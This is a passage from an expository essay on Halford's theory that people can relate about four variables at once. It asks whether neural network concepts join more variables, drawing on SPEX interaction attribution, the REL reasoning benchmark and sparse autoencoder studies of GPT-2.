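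### Predictions that could have failed

The best answer to the charge of circularity is a prediction that could have turned out wrong. In a 1993 book, Halford predicted that two- and three-year-olds could judge a balance scale by weight alone or by distance alone, but not by both together. Comparing two weights is a binary relation, which children can usually handle by the age of two. Siegler's earlier research had found no sign that children used either weight or distance before about five, and Case's theory held that they became able to judge which side would go down at three and a half to four. Halford and Dalton confirmed the prediction in 1995.

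Halford also predicted that children would become able to consider weight and distance together at a median age of five, and that their success would correlate with success on other ternary tasks. A 1996 study by Harper confirmed both predictions. These results support the claim that ternary relations are harder than binary ones, but they can't show that adults are limited to four variables.

Researchers can also measure mental effort during a task. In a 1986 study by Maybery, Bain and Halford, adults read two premises, such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "John is smarter than Stan", and then judged whether a third statement fitted them. The second premise appeared only after they had taken in the first. At some point they heard a tone and had to say "beep" as fast as they could. A slow response suggested that the main task was using much of their capacity. In a control task, the two premises,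 such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "Peter is smarter than Stan", had nobody in common, so there was nothing to combine.

Halford and colleagues expected people to respond most slowly while processing the second premise, but only if they had to combine it with the first. Maybery and colleagues found this pattern. Earlier models had predicted a heavy load from negative statements, such as "John is not as tall as Tom", but these took less effort than combining the premises.

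A slower "beep" could also mean that the two tasks interfered with each other. Berch and Foley, two of the commentators, pointed to a design by Hunt and Lansman that avoids this problem. People do an easy version of the main task alone and with a second task, but they do the hard version only alone. If their performance on the two tasks together predicts their performance on the hard version, interference during the hard version can't be the reason.

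Foley extended this design to compare the apples-and-fruit type of problem with transitive inference. Halford and colleagues count both tasks as ternary, so the two should be equally demanding. Berch and Foley suspected otherwise, because the number of fruit changes whenever the number of apples does. They found some inconclusive evidence of a difference. If researchers confirmed that two tasks with the same count impose different loads, the method would have a serious problem.

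### Reading graphs of interactions

Statistical interactions look like a good test of the limit, because people can't understand the factors one at a time. The 1998 article reports a survey of academic staff and graduate students who had experience of interpreting interactions. They named the most complex interaction they could interpret clearly and with confidence, leaving aside complications of scale and non-linear effects:

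| Most complex interaction | People |
|---|---|
| Two-way | 10 |
| Three-way | 14 |
| Four-way | 6 |

Halford and colleagues attributed the differences between answers mostly to the imprecision of the question. They took the most common answer, three-way, as a sign that people can process four variables, counting the outcome. But the survey measures what people believe they can do. A third of respondents chose two-way, which makes three variables. The differences between people may be real.

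In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain tested 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented data about one of six everyday topics, with a verbal description of the interaction. Participants, who all had experience of interpreting this kind of data, had to choose the wording that made the description match the graph. These details come from the part of the study's method description that Raemon (2019) reproduces in *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

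One of the topics was cakes, and the description started from a simple preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones. Suppose people rate the cakes as follows (these ratings are only an illustration):

| | Fresh | Frozen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Iced chocolate | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Iced carrot | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The preference for fresh cake increases by 1 from chocolate to carrot among plain cakes and by 3 among iced cakes. This difference is the three-way interaction. A fourth factor, such as whether the cake is for a party, might change the difference.

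Every factor had only two values. So that harder problems wouldn't simply have more to read, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions, which together had as many bars (eight) and about as much text. In the same way, they compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions, which together had as many bars (16).

Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press release about the study, reports that confidence also fell significantly as the interactions became more complex. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

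#### Why a four-way interaction counts as four variables

The study concludes that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process, and by that it means a four-way interaction. In the 1998 article, a four-way interaction has five variables, because the outcome counts too. The difference comes from how the sentences describe the graphs. They treat the gap between the first pair of bars (how much people prefer fresh cake to frozen) as one thing, and then describe how the other factors change it. This chunks the first factor with the outcome, which reduces the count by one:

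| Interaction | Bars | Variables, counting the outcome separately | Variables, counting the first gap as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Three-way | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Four-way | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Five-way | 32 | 6 | 5 |

In the press release, Halford describes a four-way interaction as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars", which he says amounts to a four-dimensional task. The chunk is legitimate under the fourth rule because the descriptions are about how the gap changes, not how high each bar is.

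However, the survey and the experiment support the number four only because they use different counts. If you count the gap as one variable in both, the most common answer in the survey becomes three, and if you count the outcome separately in both, the experiment's limit becomes five. The survey also asked what people could interpret with confidence, while the experiment tested what they could do at all. With either count, trained people can usually interpret three-way interactions, find four-way ones much harder and can't interpret five-way ones.

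Raemon also quotes a Wikipedia article that gives a lower limit. In its example, a French cake has more sugar if it is made with chocolate than with cream, while an Italian cake has more sugar if it is made with cream. The article counts country, ingredient and sugar as three variables and says most people can understand no more than three. Statistically, this is only a two-way interaction, and most people in the survey said they could interpret more than that. The study didn't test people without training in statistics, who might manage less.

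#### Other reasons for the difficulty

The equal numbers of bars and words make it unlikely that people failed on the four-way problems because they had more to read. The graph stayed in view, so they didn't have to remember the data. But the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

Practice is a possible confound. Researchers see two-way interactions much more often than four-way ones, so the participants probably had less experience with the harder problems. Choosing people with relevant training reduces this problem but can't remove it. Training people on four-way interactions would not settle the matter by itself, because Halford and colleagues could argue that the trainees had learned to chunk.

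The wording may also add to the difficulty. Describing a four-way interaction requires stating how one change in a difference differs from another, and such sentences are hard to follow even without a graph. The researchers matched the amount of text, but a long sentence with nested comparisons can be harder to understand than two shorter ones with the same total number of words.

People can break up this task. In the cake example, you can subtract frozen from fresh four times, subtract one difference from the other within each of two pairs, and then subtract one of those results from the other, for seven subtractions in all. A four-way interaction takes 15 and a five-way one takes 31. So a trained person with a pencil could in principle work out a five-way interaction without ever relating more than three numbers at once. The abstract of the 2005 study says only that this kind of task constrains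 decomposition.

The number of steps can't explain the findings, because two three-way interactions need 14 subtractions, almost as many as the 15 for one four-way interaction. But the number of results a person has to keep in mind does increase with each added variable. Just before the last pair of bars, a person who works through the graph in order is holding two earlier results in a three-way interaction, three in a four-way one, and four in a five-way one. People can store only about four items, so the participants may have run out of storage rather than capacity to relate variables. The participant who "had to go back" may have been working in steps and lost one of the results.

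An experiment could test whether the problem is storing results or relating the variables by letting people write down results without telling them which ones to work out. If the problem is storage, the notes should be enough. If it is relating the variables, many people would also need someone to plan the steps.

### Three numbers that must all be different

Researchers who study individual differences use a faster task called relation monitoring. A person watches a changing grid of nine three-digit numbers and presses one key if any row or column fits a rule and another if none does. Depending on the rule, the last digits in the row or column must be all the same, in ascending order or all different.

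Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence*, explain these rules using Halford's theory:

| Rule | Example | What the person has to combine | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1, 1, 1 | One relation, because the digits form a single chunk | Unary |
| Ascending | 4, 5, 6 | Two relations: 4 before 5, and 5 before 6 | Binary |
| Different | 2, 9, 5 | Three relations: 2 and 9, 9 and 5, 2 and 5 | Ternary |

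They say that "different" can't be chunked. Checking that three digits are ascending takes only two comparisons, but checking that they are all different takes three, because the first and last digits could match, as in 2, 9, 2.

In earlier studies, as the rule became more complex, accuracy fell and scores became more closely related to fluid intelligence. When people had five seconds per grid, they ran out of time on 2.8 per cent of grids for the "same" rule, 7 per cent for "ascending" and 10 per cent for "different".

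This supports the idea that chunking makes some relations easier, but it is weaker evidence about the limit. All three rules relate three digits, and Li and Birney's classification counts the relations between pairs of digits, not the variables. Three digits are all different if every pair differs, so people can check one pair at a time, as with hotel guests who need different rooms. The time limit makes this harder but does not prevent it. The grid has six rows and columns in total, so checking every pair for "different" takes up to 18 comparisons, against 12 for the other rules, which may explain the extra time-outs.

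The task also requires people to ignore the first two digits of each number and scan each new grid quickly. Li and Birney varied these demands separately from the rules, first with 39 people to set suitable time limits and then with 146. They found that neither the ability to combine relations nor the ability to control attention was related to fluid intelligence by itself, but the two together predicted it best. Researchers therefore can't use a poor score on this task to determine how many variables someone can relate.

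### Keeping only the simpler part

People who use a simpler relation may still get most answers right, so a good score doesn't prove that they used the full one.

Halford and colleagues make this point about another of Goswami's experiments, in which three- and four-year-olds saw two sets of three stacking cups. The experimenter pointed to the smallest, middle or largest cup in one set, and the child had to find the corresponding cup in the other. The cups came in twelve sizes, divided into four sets: 1, 5 and 9; 2, 6 and 10; 3, 7 and 11; and 4, 8 and 12. A child could ignore the order and choose the cup closest in size. With the first two of these sets, for example, if the experimenter pointed to size 5, the closest cup in the other set would be size 6, which is also the middle one.

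There are 36 ways to match a cup in one set with a cup in a different set. Choosing by size gives the right answer in 24 and a tie between a right and a wrong cup in eight, so choosing by size and guessing on the ties gives an expected score of (24 + 4)/36, or 78 per cent. When the two sets had different sizes and the cups were in different positions, the four-year-olds scored 86 per cent and the three-year-olds 70. Halford and colleagues conclude that these scores are no evidence of ternary processing in three-year-olds and doubtful evidence of it in four-year-olds.

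#### How much the simpler part can capture

For some relations we can work out exactly how much someone captures by considering the variables only singly and in pairs.

Take a rule with three yes/no conditions that gives 1 if all three hold and 0 otherwise, a function called AND. Suppose the eight combinations are equally likely. The average result is 1/8, and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64. To see which effects the variance comes from, write each condition as *x* = 1 if it holds and *x* = −1 if it doesn't. The rule is then

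(1 + *x*₁)/2 × (1 + *x*₂)/2 × (1 + *x*₃)/2 = (1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)/8

Seven terms remain after the constant. Three involve one condition, three involve a pair and one involves all three. The terms are uncorrelated and each contributes (1/8)² = 1/64 to the variance, so someone who uses only the effects of single conditions and pairs can capture at most six sevenths of it.

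With *n* conditions there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms of equal size, of which *n* involve one condition and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 involve a pair. The share that the simpler effects capture falls quickly:

| Conditions | Share of variance for AND | Share of variance for parity | Right answers for AND from always saying "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/7 (86%) | 0 | 88% |
| 4 | 10/15 (67%) | 0 | 94% |
| 5 | 15/31 (48%) | 0 | 97% |

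Parity is at the other extreme. In the same notation, it is the product of all the *x*s, which is 1 if an even number of conditions fail and −1 if an odd number fail. This single term involves every condition, so with three or more conditions, single and pairwise effects capture none of the variance. Machine-learning models that use only these effects can't capture any of it either.

The last column shows that a person can be right nearly all the time and still miss the only case in which the rule applies. With five conditions, someone who always says "no" is wrong in just that one case out of 32. Variance can also make the simpler effects look worse than they are. Without the three-way term, the formula above gives 7/8 when all three conditions hold and 1/8 or −1/8 otherwise, so anyone who adds up the remaining terms and says "yes" when the total is above 1/2 will always be right. But adding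 them up combines all three conditions one after another, which is segmentation. Someone who considers only one pair of conditions has to guess whenever both hold.

These shares also assume that each condition holds half the time. If each of three conditions independently holds one time in ten, the three-way term contributes 0.09³ = 0.000729 to a total variance of 0.000999, so the simpler effects capture 27 per cent. If each holds nine times in ten, they capture 99.6 per cent. The simpler relation captures the least when the rule requires several rare conditions to hold at once.

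In the University of Queensland press release, Halford gives a similar warning about work such as coordinating fire-fighting. A worker with too many variables to consider may switch to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. He thinks the risk is greatest under time pressure or when unusual combinations of circumstances are likely. Suppose a fire crew should withdraw only if the wind has changed, the water is low and one of its two exits is blocked. A commander who considers these facts two at a time would make the right decision on most days but could fail to withdraw the crew when all three are true.

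## How many variables neural network concepts join

The limit of about four variables matters for understanding neural networks if some of their concepts join many more. This seems likely, since a single unit can take thousands of numbers as input. But the number of variables a concept joins depends on what counts as a variable, and most of the evidence so far comes from networks' inputs and answers, not their internal features.

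### Counting words or features

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." The word "fails" would normally make a review worse, but "never fails" makes it better. Suppose a small network reads reviews of eight words and decides whether each one is a complaint. It has two intermediate features. *N* is 1 if any of the words is a negation, such as "never", and *F* is 1 if any of them is a word for failure, such as "fails". The network calls the review a complaint if exactly one of the features is 1:

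| Example | *N* | *F* | Complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always impresses | 0 | 0 | No |
| Never impresses | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Fails to impress | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Never fails to impress | 1 | 1 | No |

If the variables are words, judging whether eight words make a complaint involves an irreducible relation of nine variables, the eight words and the verdict. Eight neutral words can't make a complaint, but any seven of them aren't enough to rule one out, because the eighth might be "never". If the variables are the network's features, the relation has only three variables, *N*, *F* and the verdict.

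The eight words still matter because each feature depends on all of them. *N* is a summary value that keeps everything the verdict needs but doesn't show which word was the negation. Someone who already understands "the review contains a negation" can follow the last step easily, while someone who knows only the words has to learn the two features first. The count that matters for human understanding is therefore how many variables a person would have to relate in one step, counting only variables they already understand.

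### Joint effects of words in trained models

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) is a method for finding which words jointly affect a model's output. It replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records each output, and looks for a short formula that predicts the output from which words were left visible. The formula has one term for each set of words that matters, and a term's order is the number of words in its set.

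A made-up example shows why single words aren't enough. Suppose a model gives the sentence above a positive score of 2, and hiding one or both of the key words changes the score as follows:

| Visible words | Model's score | Best prediction from single words |
|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 | 1 |
| "never" only | −1 | 0 |
| "fails" only | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |

The best formula without a joint term adds 1 for each of the two words and subtracts 1 overall. It treats both "never" and "fails" as praise, the mistake Kang and colleagues attribute to methods that score each word separately. It explains only a third of the variance in the scores, and the joint term explains the rest.

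Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a small language model, using film reviews. They also tested it on a Llama model with three billion parameters, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) and questions that require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph (DROP). SPEX predicted the models' outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods limited to single words or sentences. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, human annotators had marked three as necessary for the answer, and SPEX's strongest third-order term contained exactly those three.

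They also studied a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found a fourth-order term that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. It joined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", words that recall the original puzzle.

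*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets the same information with about a tenth as many runs of the model. It fits boosted trees to the model's outputs and reads the joint effects off the trees. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of a much longer formula, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for matching pictures with captions. A 256-word review has 32,640 possible pairs of words, before counting larger groups, so the model uses very few of the possible combinations.

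Butler and colleagues used the same method with very different choices of variable:

| Variables | Number | Output explained |
|---|---|---|
| Words of a film review | 256–512 | DistilBERT's score for a positive review |
| Sentences from Wikipedia articles | 64–128 | How readily a Llama model repeats its original answer |
| Patches of a picture and words of its caption | 60–85 | How well a vision model matches the two |
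| Training images | 50,000 | How clearly a classifier favours the right class |
| Attention heads in three layers | 96 | A Llama model's accuracy on history questions |

Attention heads move information between words in a transformer. Joint effects among the heads, particularly heads in the same layer, were much larger in the later layers than in the early ones. This is the only one of the five cases in which the variables are inside the network, but a head may serve many purposes, so the number of heads that act jointly is weak evidence of how many variables a concept joins.

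### Joint effects these methods could miss

Kang and colleagues say that most of the terms they found had an order below five, but their search was designed for terms of that size. It identifies each term with an error-correcting code, which they set to correct up to five errors. Both the words in the term and any noisy readings count toward that limit. In the basic version, the code is guaranteed to identify a term of order three if noise corrupts no more than two readings, but it can't guarantee identifying a term of order six even without noise. A more elaborate decoder can do somewhat better.

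The methods also make large combinations hard to detect because of how they hide words. Each word stays visible about half the time, so a rule that requires ten particular words applies to only about one masked text in 1,024. Kang and colleagues tested their formulas on 10,000 masked versions of each text, so a formula that left out this rule would be wrong on about ten of them.

Butler and colleagues found that when a term for the joint effect of several words is important, the terms for smaller groups of those words usually are too. On average, more than 80 per cent of the sets formed by removing one word from an important term were also important. This makes pure parity rules unlikely, but not rules that require many words to all be present, since those also have terms for the smaller groups. In a simulation with joint effects of five variables and no smaller effects, the boosted trees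 did poorly, so ProxySPEX could miss such effects.

The number of terms also depends on the kind of term. Suppose each term is 1 if all of its words are visible (an AND term), or if at least one of them is (an OR term), or if an odd number of them are (a parity term). For three words, and leaving out any constant, the counts are:

| Rule | AND terms | OR terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words are visible | 1 | 7 | 7 |
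| At least one is visible | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| An odd number are visible | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The largest term has three words in every case, so the highest order does not depend on the kind of term, but a total like 200 does. SPEX uses parity terms because they keep small errors in the model's output small, whereas AND terms can amplify noise.

Both methods explain one text at a time. They can show that "never" and "fails" work together in a particular review, but a concept that applies to all reviews also has to cover "hardly disappoints" and many other phrases. Even if a model only combines words in pairs within each text, one of its features can depend on thousands of possible words across texts.

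Both research teams say that joint effects are harder for people to interpret than separate ones. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of datasets and that the human annotations for HotpotQA are a flat list, without logical combinations like those SPEX produces. Kang and colleagues scored each joint effect by the share of its sentences that the annotators had marked, so a joint effect with two of the three necessary sentences scores as highly as one with all three. The score can therefore show that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it joined the right number of them.

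### Models that use only pairs

If people can't follow large joint effects, one option is to build models without them. An explainable boosting machine predicts an outcome by adding up values from a curve for each variable and a two-way chart for each of a few selected pairs. Each part relates at most three variables, including the outcome, so a person can inspect it. How much this limits the model depends on the data. It can capture the complaint rule above exactly if its variables are *N* and *F*, but not if they are the eight separate words, because more than two words can matter together.

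Kang and colleagues' results give some idea of how much language models would lose if they could only combine words or sentences in pairs. They compared how well SPEX and pairwise methods identified the words or sentences whose removal changed the output most. The pairwise methods did about as well as SPEX on film reviews but worse on both sets of questions, with texts of 32 to 63 words or sentences. Pairs were therefore nearly enough for judging tone but not for combining facts. However, these methods describe a model that was free to use larger combinations, and a model trained from the start with only pairs might do better or worse.

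A network that compares its inputs two at a time can still represent patterns with any number of objects, because later layers can combine the comparisons. In Halford's terms, this is segmentation, with the comparisons as intermediate variables. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks that compare inputs in pairs and pass on only the results. One of them learned patterns such as "the first and third pictures match but the second differs" from as few as four examples, and could apply them to new pictures even when it had trained on only 5 of the 100 objects.

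### Language models and relational complexity

Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues (2026) applied Halford's measure to language models in *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL*. REL is a set of problems in algebra, biology and chemistry, each assigned a relational complexity. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, and concluded that accuracy falls steadily as complexity rises, even when the number of items stays the same. All three models now have stronger successors.

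The algebra problems are grids of numbers with one missing. The model has to work out the rule and choose the missing number from eight options, so guessing is right 12.5 per cent of the time. Under one rule, every number in a row is the same (complexity 1). Under others, each number adds a fixed amount to the one before (complexity 2), each row has the same *n* numbers in a different order (complexity *n*), or the last number in a row is the sum of the others, some with a minus sign (also *n*).

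Fesser and colleagues report that accuracy falls by 45 per cent as complexity rises from 3 to 9. The grid also grows from 9 numbers to 81, but its size alone can't explain the fall, because accuracy on the two simplest rules was still at least 91 per cent on grids of 900 numbers. The 45 per cent figure is in doubt. The *Falsification logbook*, an anonymous entry in a reproducibility challenge, recalculated the fall from the study's figures and got 26 percentage points, or 35 per cent. It ran no models, so it only checks the arithmetic.

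The biology problems do keep the number of items fixed. Each one gives the model aligned DNA sequences from 50 organisms or groups of organisms, along with their family tree. The model must identify which distant relatives share a stretch of DNA that they did not inherit from a common ancestor. The complexity is the number of these relatives. According to the project page, *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, accuracy averaged over the three models rises from 15 per cent for two relatives to 30 per cent for three and 35 per cent for four, then declines.

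An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right organisms, which makes long lists hard to get right even for someone who checks one organism at a time. Suppose a model finds each relative separately, with the same chance of success every time. To get all four right 35 per cent of the time, it would have to find each one about 77 per cent of the time. For longer lists, its accuracy would be 0.77 multiplied by itself once for each relative:

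| Number of relatives | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the three models | 35% | 34% | 13% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Accuracy if each relative is found separately | 35% | 27% | 7% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The models' accuracy fell more slowly than this simple calculation predicts, so the decline isn't evidence that they had to consider all the relatives together. The decline is also consistent with one of the errors the researchers describe, in which Gemini found some of the relatives and missed others.

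Another set of biology problems is closer to the graphs that Halford's participants had to interpret. GPT-5.2 was given a table showing how well a protein worked with every combination of several mutations, and had to choose the best description of how the mutations interacted. In one example, the protein scored 2.40 with neither mutation, 1.75 and 1.25 with one each, and 0.57 with both. Separate effects would give 1.75 + 1.25 − 2.40 = 0.60, almost the same, so the mutations act independently. GPT-5.2 got about 80 per cent of the two-mutation problems right, compared with 33 for guessing. With three mutations it got between 16 and 35 per cent right, depending on the protein, compared with 25 for guessing. It got 40 to 47 per cent right with four mutations, but did worse than guessing with five or six. Each added mutation doubles the length of the table, so these problems don't keep the amount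 of data fixed either.

#### Whether the problems need many variables at once

By Halford's measure, a problem with many variables can have low complexity if people can solve it in steps. REL applies this rule to only some of its problems. One chemistry problem asks whether up to 50 molecules all have the same formula. Fesser and colleagues give it a complexity of 2, because the model can keep track of the formula and check one molecule at a time.

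A sum can also be computed in easy steps. In one of the algebra examples, the rows are 723, 38, 761 and 152, 204, 356, and the last row begins 233, 279, so the answer is 233 + 279 = 512. A row of nine numbers requires seven additions, each of which relates three numbers (the total so far, the next number and the new total). By Halford's rule, the calculation has a complexity of three however long the row is, but in REL the complexity of a nine-number row is nine. For the rule about reordered rows, the model can go through a complete row one number at a time and cross off those that appear in the incomplete row, which leaves the missing number.

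The sums do become harder as the grid grows, but for another reason. The model has to discover a plus or minus sign for each column except the last. A grid of three columns has 4 possible patterns of signs, one of nine columns has 256, and one of thirty has about 537 million. Trying them all is a long search made up of easy steps. The two rules have the same assigned complexity at every grid size, so the number of variables can't explain why GPT-5.2 averaged 80 per cent on the reordered rows and 28 per cent on the sums.

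The chemistry problems show the same pattern. Average scores fell by 39.7 points from the easiest of the three problems to the hardest, but 27.6 points of that drop came between two problems that both have a complexity of 2. The researchers attribute this gap to the difficulty of working out each item, which they measure separately from the number of items. GPT-5.2 scored 50 per cent on the easiest problem, a yes/no question, which is the same as guessing.

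Fesser and colleagues tested whether steps help by giving a model written instructions for the DNA problem. The instructions were to find groups that share a stretch of DNA, keep the groups that do so repeatedly, and then check them against the tree. Accuracy rose from 45 to 65 per cent with four relatives and from 15 to 25 per cent with ten, but stayed at 5 per cent with 25. They conclude that the models have trouble keeping many items connected at once. But the model still had to keep track of all the groups, so the trouble could equally be in storing them. Raising the limit on the models' reasoning from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) also helped only a little, and the limit was still low for a search through many patterns of signs.

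In the Kempner Institute's *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, Marinka Zitnik, one of the researchers, describes the results as showing the kind of reasoning that models "fundamentally fail at". The evidence is too weak for that, because models also do worse on long problems with small steps. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tested five models on phrases about personal relations, such as "Ann's friend's parent", which can be worked out one link at a time. Average accuracy fell from 93.0 to 82.4 per cent as the questions became more complex.

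### From performance to internal features

REL measures whether models answer correctly, not how many variables their internal features join. A model may have a feature that depends on thousands of words and still fail to add nine numbers with unknown signs. It may also solve a problem with many variables by passing intermediate results from layer to layer, even if no single feature joins all the variables.

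*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It examined the internal activity of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as they processed relations of three to six arguments. For comparison, it recombined the same words so that they no longer belonged to one relation. The models' activity had extra structure for the true relations, and this was strongest at the rank (a count of independent dimensions) that matched the number of arguments. This is evidence that the activity reflects how many things a relation in the text joins. It doesn't show that a single feature joins them all, because the structure could be spread over several features that each handle two or three arguments.

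A direct test would start from one internal feature, list the earlier features that affect it, and look for joint effects among them, as Butler and colleagues did with attention heads. People would already have to understand the earlier features. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into separate features, could supply candidates. It is well established that trained language models respond to combinations of two to four words or sentences, and that accounting for these combinations improves predictions of the models' outputs. Without a direct test, it is still an assumption that networks contain many concepts that people could understand only by relating five or more familiar variables at once.

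## Giving a neural network's concept a single name

If a network has a concept that joins more variables than a person can relate at once, researchers can use conceptual chunking, which means naming the concept and treating it as one thing. They can then ask when the concept is active, what follows from it and how it combines with other concepts, but not how its parts relate. Unlike velocity, whose formula people learn at school, a network's concept has usually already formed when researchers find it, and they have to work out what is inside it.

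### How sparse autoencoders find features

One popular way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight of them on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each works in three steps:

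1. The autoencoder takes in a list of activations *x* from one place in the language model. In GPT-2 Small, the list has 768 numbers.
2. An encoder computes an activation for every feature, *f*(*x*) = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where σ sets most of the results to zero.
3. A decoder has a direction for each feature, which is also a list of 768 numbers. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get an approximation *x̂* of the original list.

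Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*(*x*))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the number or strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every input, and few of them would mean anything to a person. The eight autoencoders had between 768 and 98,304 features, but on average only 35 to 44 were active at a time.

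Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it and writing a short description, or by asking a language model to do so. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini texts that activated a feature to varying degrees and asked it for an explanation that fit them.

Someone who knows that a feature is called "famous physicist" can predict which texts will activate it. The name doesn't tell them how the parts of the concept combine. Here are two possible rules:

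| The text is about | Activation if both parts are necessary | Activation if the parts add up |
|---|---|---|
| A famous physicist | 2 | 2 |
| A famous singer | 0 | 1 |
| An unknown physicist | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The texts with the highest activation are about famous physicists under both rules, so someone who read only those would choose the same name for either one. But fame and physics interact under the first rule and have separate effects under the second. Texts with weaker activations help to tell the rules apart, though a name of two or three words may be too short to express the difference. So "famous physicist" is a label, in the sense used for chunks, only for someone who has learned the rule behind it.

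#### The sparsity penalty also makes chunks

The autoencoder can form chunks itself, because the penalty is lower when it uses fewer features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two to describe a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and would need only the "blue square" feature.

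A common version of the penalty adds up the activations. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and have length 1, and the network represents a blue square as their sum. The small autoencoder gives each feature an activation of 1, for a total of 2. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so the larger autoencoder can use a single "blue square" feature with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the blue square perfectly, but the larger autoencoder's penalty is about 30 per cent lower.

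The combined feature makes it simpler to state a rule that applies only to blue squares. It also hides that blue squares and blue circles are the same colour. Our names for them make this obvious, but someone who knew the nine features only by number would have to discover it.

Chunking by giving each combination of values its own name also requires many more names as the number of variables grows. Six variables with ten values each need 60 features if each value has its own, but a million if each combination does.

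### Splitting a feature into smaller ones

Leask and colleagues tested whether large autoencoders really do learn such combinations. They trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, so its inputs were 49,152 features instead of activations from the language model. It had to rebuild each direction from a set of 2,304 smaller features and used about four of them on average. For example:

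| Original feature | Smaller features |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Fame; scientists and their work; outer space; German things; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Playing sport; sports leagues; Ireland; an initial R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

This is a form of unchunking, and it reveals things that few people would guess from the name, such as a link between Android and Californian cities.

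To check the result, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's smaller parts and asked which of five original features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so the test shows that the parts have the right general subject. A harder test would use similar features as the wrong options, such as other scientists when the original feature represents a scientist.

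The unchunking is also incomplete. The smaller features explain about 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so they miss much of what distinguishes one feature from another. They also break down only the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction, and not the encoder's separate rule for when the feature is active. So we learn that the Einstein direction is roughly a sum of "scientist", "famous", "German" and so on, but not whether all of these must be present for the feature to be active. To find that out, researchers would have to study features earlier in the network.

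The Einstein feature breaks up into parts that together describe one person, but other features break up into separate cases. Earlier researchers found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text. In a larger autoencoder, it became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The researchers called this feature splitting. Someone who knows the old name only has to learn that it covers three kinds of text, and has no joint effect to understand.

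Larger autoencoders also learn features that smaller ones lack altogether. Leask and colleagues compared an autoencoder of 1,536 features with one of 768 and found 657 features in the larger one whose directions were not close to any in the smaller one. One was active on the phrase "make sure". When they added such features to the smaller autoencoder, its reconstructions tended to improve. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose whichever suits the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small language models.

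It is hard to count the variables in a concept when the count depends on the size of the autoencoder. "Blue square" is one variable in the larger autoencoder and two in the smaller. Researchers using Halford's method have the same difficulty deciding what counts as one entity to a person, but they can at least check their decision against how people behave.

### Recurring patterns of activity

*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) takes the idea of chunking from psychology. It describes recurring patterns in the activity of language models and of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. It treats each pattern as a unit and aims to explain the network's computation as interactions between these units.

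If each recurring pattern had a name, a person could follow a network's activity as a series of familiar states without tracking the thousands of numbers in each one. But they wouldn't see how those numbers relate to one another, or any differences between two occurrences of the same pattern. Those differences can be safely ignored only if they don't affect what the network does next, and the fact that a pattern recurs isn't enough to show that.

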